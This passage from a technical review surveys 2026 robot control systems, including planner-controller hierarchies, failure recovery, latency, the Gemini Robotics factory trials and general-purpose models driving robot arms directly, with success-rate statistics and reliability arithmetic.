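The overall gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the average is weak evidence. The individual tasks are more informative. More than half of the extra successes came from the cooking task, where the main obstacle was adding salt. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, and the flat policy tended to add it repeatedly or not at all. The planner could avoid both errors because it kept a written record of completed steps. In the milk tea task, the remaining failures came when the robot attached the lid or inserted the straw, which a better plan does not fix.

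A written record can also be wrong. It may lag behind if the planner does not register that a step is finished, or run ahead if the planner records a failed grasp as a success. Cai and colleagues took existing demonstrations, replaced the correct record with one from an earlier or later point, and trained the planner to restore the correct one from the images. The planner learned to leave the record alone and retry after an empty grasp, and to go back a step after dropping an object. They limited the examples that moved the record backwards to at most 15%, because too many could have taught the planner to change correct records.

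*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) uses a similar record, which the planner rewrites each time it issues a command. The paper also reports higher success on long tasks.

Cai and colleagues then let the planner compare options. When the planner's confidence is low, it proposes several next steps. A second model generates an image of the likely result of each, a third scores the images, and the process repeats from the best ones. A final model then chooses the command. Across three tasks, this raised successes from 16 to 23 of 30 trials, a gain of about two standard errors. When the robot had to sort books from a starting order it had not trained on, the planner predicted the right next step 74% of the time with this search and 50% without it. Catching a mistake this way takes only computing time, whereas a detector finds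 it after the robot has changed the scene.

### Attempt, check and recover

A system can also leave the flat policy in charge and intervene only when it fails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDuo*, do this with two controllers and a program that a language model writes at the start of each task:

1. The first controller attempts the whole task from the full instruction.
2. A success detector checks the result, and the program ends if the task is complete.
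3. Otherwise, a second controller works through the task as a list of short steps, such as grasping a bowl or placing it in a drawer. The program checks before each attempt whether the step is already done, and allows at most three attempts per step.

The researchers trained the second controller on 9,214 short clips cut from existing demonstrations. Each clip ends when the effect of the movement is complete, for example when the fingers have released the object. The same boundaries served as training labels for the detector.

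On LIBERO's Long tasks, with 500 trials, RoboDuo raised π0.5's success from 93.6% to 96.2%, which removed about 40% of the failures. The gain was much larger on Object tasks with a changed goal, where success rose from 25.2% to 55.8%. With X-VLA, a weaker controller under these changes, average success over all changed tasks rose only from 5.0% to 5.7%. RoboDuo can finish work that the first controller left incomplete, but only if at least one of the two controllers has the necessary skill. On a real two-armed robot that arranged fruit, success rose from 11 to 16 of 30 trials, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues note that the accuracy of the completion check limits all of these gains.

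Repeating a step does not help if the robot is working on the wrong object. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) separates wrong-target failures from failures of execution, because each needs a different remedy. In one example, the robot had to pick up the bowl that was not between a plate and a small dish, but it grasped the one between them.

FIT-MAC first matches the instruction to an object in the image and stores the match. While the controller works, software checks whether the match still fits the scene, and whether the gripper is getting closer to the object or the object closer to its destination. If the match is wrong, the software finds the target again and rewrites the controller's command. If the match is right but nothing has moved for a set time, a simple hand-written controller takes over. It either steers the gripper above the object, grasps it and lifts it, or carries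 the object to its destination and lets go.

With OpenVLA as the controller, average success over ten kinds of change to LIBERO tasks rose from 45.9% to 78.7%. The average was 73.5% without the remedy for wrong targets and 54.7% without the hand-written controller. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore came from replacing the learned controller's movements, and less from correcting its choice of object.

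The large gains on changed goals also call for caution. RoboDuo points out that the official version of this benchmark gives the robot the original instruction but scores it on the new goal, so a flat policy is almost bound to fail. In Li and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 alone succeeded in 1% of trials with changed goals on the Object tasks. In RoboDuo's tests, which matched the instruction to the goal, it succeeded in 25.2%.

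FIT-MAC also intervened when it did not need to. OpenVLA alone succeeded in 98% of Object trials in which only the objects' appearance or identity changed, yet FIT-MAC intervened in 99.8% of trials in that condition. Adding FIT-MAC to π0.5 in the same condition lowered success from 98% to 92%, and adding it to π0 on a set of Spatial tasks lowered success from 97% to 83%. A recovery system can therefore cause failures by interrupting a controller that would have succeeded.

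### Commands that go out of date

All of these checks and repairs take time, and in most of the tests nothing moved while the robot waited. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how delay affects success when the target is moving. They modified four LIBERO tasks so that the target, such as a basket, a plate or a cabinet, moved along a closed path, and varied how long the controller took to compute each action chunk. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but on another only from 86.5% to 74.0%. Because of the delay, the target has moved by the time the robot acts on the image, which matters most when the task needs precision. If the robot also stops while it computes, it fails at tasks that need continuous motion.

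Suppose the controller executes *H* actions from each chunk and the computation takes as long as *L* actions. If the robot pauses to compute, the image used to choose an action is on average (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* actions old. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of 100 milliseconds, that is 2 + 2 = 4 actions, or 200 milliseconds, in which the target moves 2 centimetres. If the arm keeps moving and the software starts each computation as soon as the last one ends, the average age is (3*L* − 1)/2 actions, or 125 milliseconds, and the target moves 1.25 centimetres, but this requires more computations.

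The planner's delays are much longer than these controller delays. In τ₀-VLA, the planner refreshes its command about once a second, while the controller runs about 30 times a second and uses the latest command. If the planner is slow or fails, the controller keeps carrying out the old command. A target at the same speed moves 10 centimetres in one second and 80 in the eight seconds of Hu and colleagues' timer. A command that only names the object still works after the target moves, but "move left to the mug" may not, and neither works once someone has taken the mug away.

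HiRT's results had already shown how much an outdated vector can degrade performance. Two navigation systems for robots in moving surroundings try to reduce this effect in different ways. *TIC-VLA* (2026) trains the controller on delayed guidance and tells it how old the guidance is and how far the robot has moved since, so that it can reinterpret "the doorway is two metres ahead" after the robot has moved one metre. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) passes on intermediate results with every token the large model produces, so the fast network receives new guidance while the large model is still reasoning.

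## 2026: what the large laboratories report from real robots

Researchers set the delays and errors in these experiments themselves, and most of the tests ran in simulation. Evidence from complete systems on real robots comes mainly from the companies that build them. They choose the tasks, run the trials and publish a percentage, often without the number of attempts. Google DeepMind's figures for 2026 include one from a working car factory.

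### Gemini Robotics 2 and its planner

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models that Google DeepMind released on 30 July. Gemini Robotics ER (embodied reasoning) 2 is the planner. Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, is the controller. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller controller that runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network connection.

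Earlier Gemini controllers moved only the upper body of a humanoid. The new one also makes it walk, crouch and balance. In one demonstration, Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, had to store a watering can in a green bin at the bottom of a set of shelves. The robot fetched the can from a table, carried it a few steps and placed it in that bin.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how a developer gives the planner, ER 2, a list of tools, which are functions it may call. These can include a controller that accepts instructions in words, a navigation program or a web search. ER 2 receives live video and sound, calls a tool, and keeps reasoning while the robot moves, so the robot does not have to stop between steps. In one example, ER 2 had Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, fetch a snack by calling Spot's own functions for walking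 and grasping. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, with extra training on robot-related reasoning.

ER 2 also judges when a step is finished. In progress classification, one of Google's two tests of this ability, the model puts each video frame into one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. ER 2 chose the right band for 57.4% of frames, where random guessing would get about 20%. Picking a neighbouring band in the middle of a task may do little harm. But the top band covers both "almost finished" and "finished", so the band alone isn't enough to determine when to stop.

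The other test, moment finding, is closer to a termination rule. The model has to find when something important happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2's accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. That delay hardly matters when a robot is putting a cup on a shelf, but a pot that pours 30 millilitres a second would add nearly 30 millilitres in that time, which can overfill a cup.

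Hansen and Xu also found that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, with a learned controller on a real robot, with a learned controller in simulation, and with a person steering the robot remotely in place of the controller. The comparison with a person is the most informative about planning, because a person rarely fumbles a simple step, so most of the remaining failures should come from the planner. Shi and colleagues had instead put a person in the planner's place to test Hi Robot's controller.

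### Easy and hard tasks for the same controller

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates from Google's own charts. One trained network controlled all three set-ups.

| Robot and hands | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
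| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands (five fingers, 22 movable joints) | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into sets | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

To screw in a bulb, the hand must first line up the threads, whereas a bulb already in its socket stays in line while the fingers turn it. This difference probably explains much of the 56-point gap. Although precise insertion sounds harder than ordinary picking and placing, the grippers did better at it, probably because a general test varies the objects more.

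All five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task. If so, the standard error near 40% is about 10 percentage points. The four low-scoring tasks could then be equally hard, but the gap between unscrewing and screwing is about five standard errors.

The robots were also slow. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, they pause over movements that a person makes without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said that robots still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

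Parada writes that the smaller controller, On-Device 2, typically needs fewer than 200 examples and a few hours to adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports how success rates changed with more data per task. On the SO101, a low-cost arm, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, while the previous version reached 6.7%. On a robot from the company Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, against 33.3% for the previous version. Even with the most data, the new version still failed about a quarter of the time on the Dexmate robot and nearly half the time on the SO101.

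### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a car production line

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next controller as Google's most capable so far. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

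These are relative gains. A 30% gain on a success rate of 50% gives 65%, not 80%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports three single tasks:

- closing the lid of a toolbox, from 0% to 93%;
- taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, from 29% to 75%;
- sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, from 0% to 52%.

The mug result is a relative gain of about 160%, so the published range probably describes averages over groups of tasks. The dustpan result is hard to interpret without a named baseline. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the 0% in November must come from a different model, robot or version of the task. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", but a person would rarely fail at any of these three tasks.

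The best-known result comes from a trial with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz at two car plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In a task called kitting, Apollo 2 robots took loose metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into sorted containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the Gemini Robotics ER model managed the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

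宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, a few weeks of further training improved the model markedly, and its performance dropped only slightly on the real Mercedes-Benz line. The small drop suggests that the system tolerated the move from the practice set-up to a factory. The extra training also means that the 96% is the result of tuning for one job.

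According to 凤凰网科技, Google described the trial as a proof of concept and did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the runs or the pace of the line. Neither that outlet nor Gasgoo reports how many times humans intervened.

### What 96% means on a production line

If a robot handles *r* parts an hour and succeeds on each with probability *p*, it fails *r*(1 − *p*) times an hour on average. At 60 parts an hour, a 96% success rate gives 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 failures an hour. The table extends this to an eight-hour shift of 480 parts, assuming failures are independent.

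| Success per part | Average time between failures | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 minutes | 19 | practically zero |
| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 0.5 | 62% |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising a robot's success rate from 96% to 99.9% cuts its failures by a factor of 40. But a robot that gets 25% faster at the same success rate fails 25% more often per hour.

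The effect of 2.4 failures an hour depends on the kind of failure. If the robot drops a bracket beside the bin and an attendant needs two minutes to fix the problem, failures take up about five minutes of the attendant's time per hour, and one attendant could in principle look after a dozen robots. A bracket in the wrong slot that nobody notices is worse, because it reaches the assembly line in the wrong order. A success rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

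It also matters whether the 96% is a rate per bracket or per container. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If 96% is the rate per bracket, only 66% of containers are completely correct. If it is the rate per container, the robot handles about 99.6% of single brackets correctly. It matters, too, whether the figure includes retries. If 96% is the rate for first attempts, and the planner detects every failure and tries once more with the same odds, the rate rises to 99.8%, or one failure about every ten hours. If the 96% already includes retries, that improvement has already been counted.

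Without a trial count, the failure rate is uncertain. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 80% to 99%. At 60 parts an hour, that is between twelve failures an hour and fewer than one every two hours. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval runs from 94.6% to 97%. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, or 50 hours of work at the same speed.

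### Physical Intelligence, Figure and Generalist

The start-up Generalist announced in 2026 that its model GEN-1 reached a 99% success rate on certain tasks. At 60 operations an hour, that still means about five failures in an eight-hour shift. About 300 attempts without a failure, or five hours of work, would be enough to support the 99% figure. The figure covers only certain tasks, and a company that chooses the tasks can leave out those on which its model does badly.

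Physical Intelligence worked on the failures that remain after a controller has learned from demonstrations. Its model π\*0.6, from November 2025, also learns from its own attempts:

1. The robot tries the task, and a person takes over when it is about to fail. Software records both the attempts and the corrections.
2. A separate network learns to estimate from the images how long the robot still needs to finish, with failed attempts counted as very long.
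3. Software uses these estimates to label each recorded action as good or bad. If the estimate falls from 40 seconds to 30 while only 5 seconds pass, the action gained 5 seconds and counts as good.
4. The controller trains on all the recordings with the label as part of its input. On the job, software always sets the label to "good".

Plain imitation would copy the bad actions along with the good ones, but the labels make even failed attempts useful. Physical Intelligence reported that, on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and cut failures by at least half, compared with training without it. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. For factory work, completed tasks per hour is a better measure than success rate alone because it reflects speed as well as failures. A robot that attempts 60 parts an hour and succeeds on 90% finishes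 54. One that attempts 80 and succeeds on 85% finishes 68, but leaves twice as many failures for somebody to deal with.

Figure's Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network below the two in the first Helix. It runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the humanoid balanced while the network above it directs the whole body from camera images. In the company's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in about four minutes. Figure counted 61 separate actions and no resets.

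One complete run can't give a success rate, but finishing such runs regularly requires very reliable actions. If the 61 actions succeed independently, a robot needs a success rate of about 98.9% per action to finish half of its runs, and 99.8% to finish nine out of ten. A long demonstration is therefore better evidence of reliable actions than a short one, provided that it was not the best of many attempts.

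### A public test for comparison

In a public test, the organisers choose the tasks and every team faces the same ones. The BEHAVIOR challenge, first held at the end of 2025, had a simulated household robot carry out 50 tasks, most of them several minutes long. The score was the share of the goal that the robot achieved, so partly finished tasks earned points. The winning entry scored 26%.

The winning team built its entry on π0.5 and added a component that tracked which stage of a task the robot had reached, because the stage was often unclear from the camera images alone. Cai and colleagues solve the same problem in the planner with a written record of completed steps.

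The 26% and the 96% from the car plants can both be correct, because the factory robot repeated one short operation after weeks of training for it, while the challenge covered 50 long and varied tasks. A robot with a 96% success rate on single steps would complete only 44% of tasks with 20 steps. The simulation also adds difficulties, such as contact physics that differ from those of real objects.

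Google's planner, ER 2, is open to all developers, but Google gives its controllers only to selected partners and testers. Other researchers can therefore check how well ER 2 judges a video, but most can't repeat the trials of the robot hands.

### Which layer is responsible for safety

In its model card for On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends dividing safety between layers. The reasoning model should handle safety that depends on meaning, low-level control software should plan collision-free paths and limit force, and the robot's hardware should have its own safeguards.

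The planner gets the first of these jobs because the danger often comes from the request rather than the movement. Pouring bleach into a fish tank takes the same motion as pouring water. The On-Device controller outputs only movements, so it can't produce an objection or a clarifying question.

Google tests such knowledge with a family of benchmarks named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, measured whether models understand everyday facts about physical danger, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests a model that directs a controller. It covers three abilities:

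- declining to call the controller for an unsafe action;
- predicting whether the robot can carry out the task at all;
- asking a person for help when the situation is unclear.

ER 2 has to estimate feasibility from the video and what it has learned about the robot, whereas SayCan used affordance scores.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models on two other benchmarks, one for following stated safety rules and one for noticing people nearby. In a test with a humanoid, ER 2 stopped the robot when a person was near and let it continue only once the area was clear. In Google's test of attempts to talk a robot into unsafe actions with disguised requests, Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newer general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% and ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网科技.

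Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses a form of guidance at run time to behave more safely around obstacles and people. If this guidance works as in DeLock, it pushes each round of the controller's calculation in a preferred direction, so a push away from obstacles could change the arm's path without retraining the network. This moves part of collision avoidance from conventional software into the learned controller, which does not guarantee that every path is safe.

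The need for the lower layers is clearest when a robot has to stop near people. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in half a second. The planner has to detect the person and send the command, and the robot has to slow down, before the two collide. If the planner runs in a data centre, a lost connection can delay or block the command. A humanoid may also fall over if it freezes mid-step.

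Google does not present the planner as a substitute for certified equipment. An earlier page, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, states that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms for ER 2 forbid safety-critical use, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage.

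## Autumn 2026: general-purpose models control the arm directly

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Within weeks, several research groups connected it to robot arms with no trained controller in between. Astra acts as both planner and controller, choosing the gripper's next position from the camera images, while ordinary geometry software works out the joint movements.

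Earlier models could do little of this. *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 could produce gripper paths but relied on separate networks to locate the objects. In a test that Anthropic published in July 2026, leading models completed at most 5.5% of a set of LIBERO tasks.

### One turn of the loop

Zhang and colleagues set two rules for their test. No learned policy may stand between the language model and the robot, and nobody may train the model further on robot data for the test. Their robot has two arms, and one turn works as follows:

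1. The software sends the model three camera images, the position, orientation and opening of both grippers (14 numbers), the joint angles, and the number of simulation steps left. The model also receives the text of all earlier turns, but images from only the latest two.
2. The model replies with one command. It can give up, or it can name the values it wants to change, such as a new height for the right gripper, and add a short note explaining why.
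3. Geometry software checks the target and plans a path for the joints. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
4. The robot carries out the whole movement.
5. The next observation reports how far the gripper ended up from the target, for example 20 millimetres, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 needs no learning. Engineers call it inverse kinematics, which means finding the joint angles that put the gripper in a given place. Suppose a flat arm has two links of 30 centimetres each and must reach a point 40 centimetres from its shoulder. If θ is the angle by which the elbow bends away from straight, trigonometry gives

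cos θ = (0.40² − 0.30² − 0.30²) / (2 × 0.30 × 0.30) = −0.11

so the elbow bends by about 96 degrees. An arm with six joints needs more equations of the same kind.

The software has no "pick up" function, so to pick up a cup the model has to choose a position above it, a wrist angle, a path down, when to close the fingers and how to lift. It also gets no depth measurements, so it must estimate distances from flat images. If the cup slips during a movement, the model can't react until the movement ends.

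### RoboDojo: first place with a 22.5% success rate

RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks in five groups and a public leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, for a total of 2,100 trials, and compared it with the 40 trained policies on the leaderboard. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials. The best trained policy, DM0.5, reached 19.3%, and π0.5 reached 6.9%. Astra's lead over DM0.5 is about two and a half standard errors.

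The geometry software alone can't explain the result, because with the same software and prompt, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 1.9%.

Astra's scores vary widely across types of task, which its average doesn't show. In the table, "open instructions" covers tasks in which words or pictures specify the goal, such as completing an equation with the right block.

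| Group of tasks | Astra | Best trained policy in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Open instructions | 31.0% | 4.4% |
| Generalization (changed scenes) | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 20.4% |

The contrast is sharper for single tasks:

| Task | Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
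| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pick the matching mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 59% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |

Many of the failures were physical. Astra never completed the mahjong task in 50 trials, though it chose the right tile in one recorded episode. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Its gripper also missed an object on a moving conveyor. Zhang and colleagues caution that these recordings don't distinguish a lack of physical knowledge from the limits of the set-up, which supplies only colour images and single point-to-point movements.

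The comparison with the leaderboard is also not quite fair. Astra's prompt described each task and the stages that earn points, using the benchmark's own documentation, and the researchers did not rerun the trained policies with that text. But the trained policies had learned from robot recordings, so each side had information that the other lacked. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, which may include material about the benchmark.

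Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra corrects itself when its inputs are wrong. They repeated eight scenes in which it had picked up the named object, this time disturbing the system without telling the model. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in six with the images mirrored, in four with the coordinate axes reversed, and in three when every movement missed its target by an average of 10 centimetres. In one run with reversed axes, Astra wrote in its fifth note that it had forward and back the wrong way round, and it went on to lift the scissors. The tool description contained a hint, because the permitted range of each coordinate had also changed sign.

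The team stopped the official test on real robots early after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials that the team kept was a complete success, but these trials are a selected sample and don't give a reliable success rate. Trained policies did finish the same 18-task protocol. π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% of its trials and OpenWAM, another leaderboard policy, in 24.4%.

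### GPT-GEAR: where the precision goes

In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave Astra a larger set of tools called GPT-GEAR. Each movement command shifts a gripper by up to 20 centimetres and turns it by up to 90 degrees. Other tools let the model look up earlier images or use a demonstration. The researchers ran 10 or 20 trials on each of 164 tasks from five simulated benchmarks.

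| Benchmark | Astra | Highest figure quoted for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC (tasks that need touch) | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboDojo | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| RoboCasa GR1 (humanoid with fingered hands) | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Astra did worst by far on the humanoid hands, which have many more joints to coordinate than a two-finger gripper.

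Two features of the set-up raise Astra's scores. The prompt included a demonstration of each task, with images, written steps and the recorded movements. When Astra judged that it had finished, it could also check with the simulator whether the task was complete, and continue if it wasn't. Real robots don't have a perfect success detector like this.

Smaller experiments show that errors in judging depth make precision hard. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks with 40 trials per condition, Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials with ordinary images, 60% when it also received the cameras' positions and settings, and 67.5% with a true depth map. In three examples, its own depth estimates were off by 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres on average. That is accurate enough to approach a bowl, but a charger test in another benchmark allows an error of at most 5 millimetres.

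Touch data helped more than depth data. On five contact tasks with 20 trials each, success was 14% with images alone, 30% with pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when software wrote the measured forces as text. Hu and colleagues' planners had also done better when they received contact data as text.

Zhou and colleagues then built LIBERO-GeoMotion, 36 scenes with easily understood goals but difficult movements. The robot has to turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening, stand a book upright in a slot, or grip a mango across its short side next to a vase. Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11%). With a demonstration in the prompt, it succeeded in 18. It often chose a movement that worked at first but blocked the next step. In one LIBERO-Plus task, it opened a drawer that stood between the gripper and the bowl it had to put inside.

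The real-robot test used a wheeled machine with two arms and gave each task five trials per condition.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration of a similar task |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grasp a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
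| **All** | **40%** | **80%** |

The overall gain is about three standard errors. Astra failed in ways a person would consider clumsy, twisting the wrist until a joint reached its limit and knocking over the shelf.

RoboDojo gave the opposite result for demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues compared 340 pairs of trials with and without one demonstration. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was given as images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% as a written description. The written description turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, a difference of about four standard errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the demonstrated scene. Zhou and colleagues tested other tasks and supplied several kinds of information together, so the two studies don't show which difference explains their opposite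 results.

Astra is also slow. Episodes averaged 7.8 minutes on LIBERO-Plus, about nine times as long as with a trained policy, and 28 minutes on RoboDojo. In the smaller LIBERO-Plus experiments, an episode took about 20 to 35 actions. If the full benchmark is similar, each action took about 13 to 23 seconds.

### Memory tasks, other models and a small pilot

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) tested Astra on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that a robot can't solve from the current image alone, such as finding a cube after containers have covered it and swapped places. Astra kept the whole episode in its context, with a camera image for every 0.15 seconds of simulated time, and specified each gripper position. It succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes, or 92.1%. The highest-scoring trained entry on the leaderboard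 reached 60.8%. People reached 90.5%, but they only chose skills, which the simulator then executed.

The most important comparison for the division of work is with a system in which Astra planned for a controller trained on RoboMME and a learned monitor judged progress. That system reached 79.1%, 13 points less than Astra alone. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two systems also used different motion software and images, so the gap doesn't prove that the controller was the weak part.

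Most of Astra's failures happened at the end of a task or at a moment that required precise timing. In 25 of the 63 failed episodes, it declared success too early. In 23 of those, it had pushed a cube to the target but left the gripper closed, which the test does not accept. Another 23 failures came from one task in which the robot must press a button just as a moving cube reaches its target. Astra pressed too late in 11 of them and touched the button by accident in the other 12.

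The researchers adjusted the prompt after seeing results on the test episodes. In an earlier run, Astra failed all 50 episodes of one task because it confused left and right, as the camera faces the robot. After the researchers added a sentence about this to the prompt, Astra solved 49 of 50 in the final run.

Other models besides Astra have such abilities. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases from existing benchmarks and one new benchmark. It includes 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks, each run once per model.

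| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |

The top three models in manipulation score within about one standard error of each other, and Gemini moves ahead of Opus if each source benchmark counts equally. Planning skill did not predict manipulation skill, since Astra led Opus by 32 points in planning but did not lead in manipulation. The Arena keeps each benchmark's own interface, and some interfaces include ready-made skills, so its scores cover more than direct control of the gripper.

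One part of the Arena asks the robot to reach five goals in a row. Astra reached the first goal in seven or eight of ten sequences and the third in seven. Fable reached the first about as often but never the third. Many models also made programming errors. Of 65 sequences with such an error, the models got their code running again in 62 but finished only three.

A very small test on another real robot was less encouraging. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly study how a trained policy can use demonstrations, but they also ran Astra on the easiest and hardest of their 16 tasks, with five attempts per condition. Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts and never finished sorting items into containers. Giving it ten demonstrations changed neither result. Astra always identified the right objects, and when it accidentally pushed the peg away, it reached further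 and tried again. They concluded that trained policies still have the advantage in physical execution.

### The trained controller becomes a tool

If a general model is good at choosing targets and bad at contact, a designer can give it a trained controller for the contact alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness VLA*, offer the planner seven functions for moving an arm. Six are conventional, such as moving the gripper to a point, turning the wrist or letting go. The seventh runs a frozen vision-language-action model for a short burst, with a command and a condition for stopping early. An invented plan for putting milk in a basket could be:

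1. Move the gripper to a point near the milk carton.
2. Run the trained controller with "pick up the milk carton" until the gripper holds something.
3. Move the gripper above the basket.
4. Release.

In this arrangement, the planner also moves the arm through free space, where geometry is enough, and hands over to the controller only for the grasp. The controller starts close to the right object, so it is less likely to reach for a familiar one elsewhere. If the grasp fails, the planner can move the arm to a better starting position and call the controller again. RoboDuo also retries failed steps, but both of its controllers are trained models.

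The planner first practises on one version of each task, where it can reset the scene and try again. It saves the sequence that worked, replacing fixed coordinates with instructions to find the object. It also writes general notes, such as how to recognise that the gripper has closed on nothing. During the test it can't reset the scene.

On the standard LIBERO tasks, this system succeeded in 384 of 400 trials (96.0%). The trained controller alone succeeded in 95.3%, so the planner added nothing measurable where the controller already worked. The system beat the strongest comparable method by 38.6 percentage points on LIBERO-Pro, which changes the targets and positions, and by 27.1 points on RoboCasa365, a set of household kitchen tasks. The practice phase gave the system experience with each task that a frozen controller doesn't get.

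A general model can also write the code for the fast layer, which extends the approach of Code as Policies. In a side experiment of the RoboDojo study, Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program for two simulated robot hands at a piano. The program sets 45 joint positions 20 times a second, far faster than Astra could choose them one by one. Astra could try the program in the simulator and revise it.

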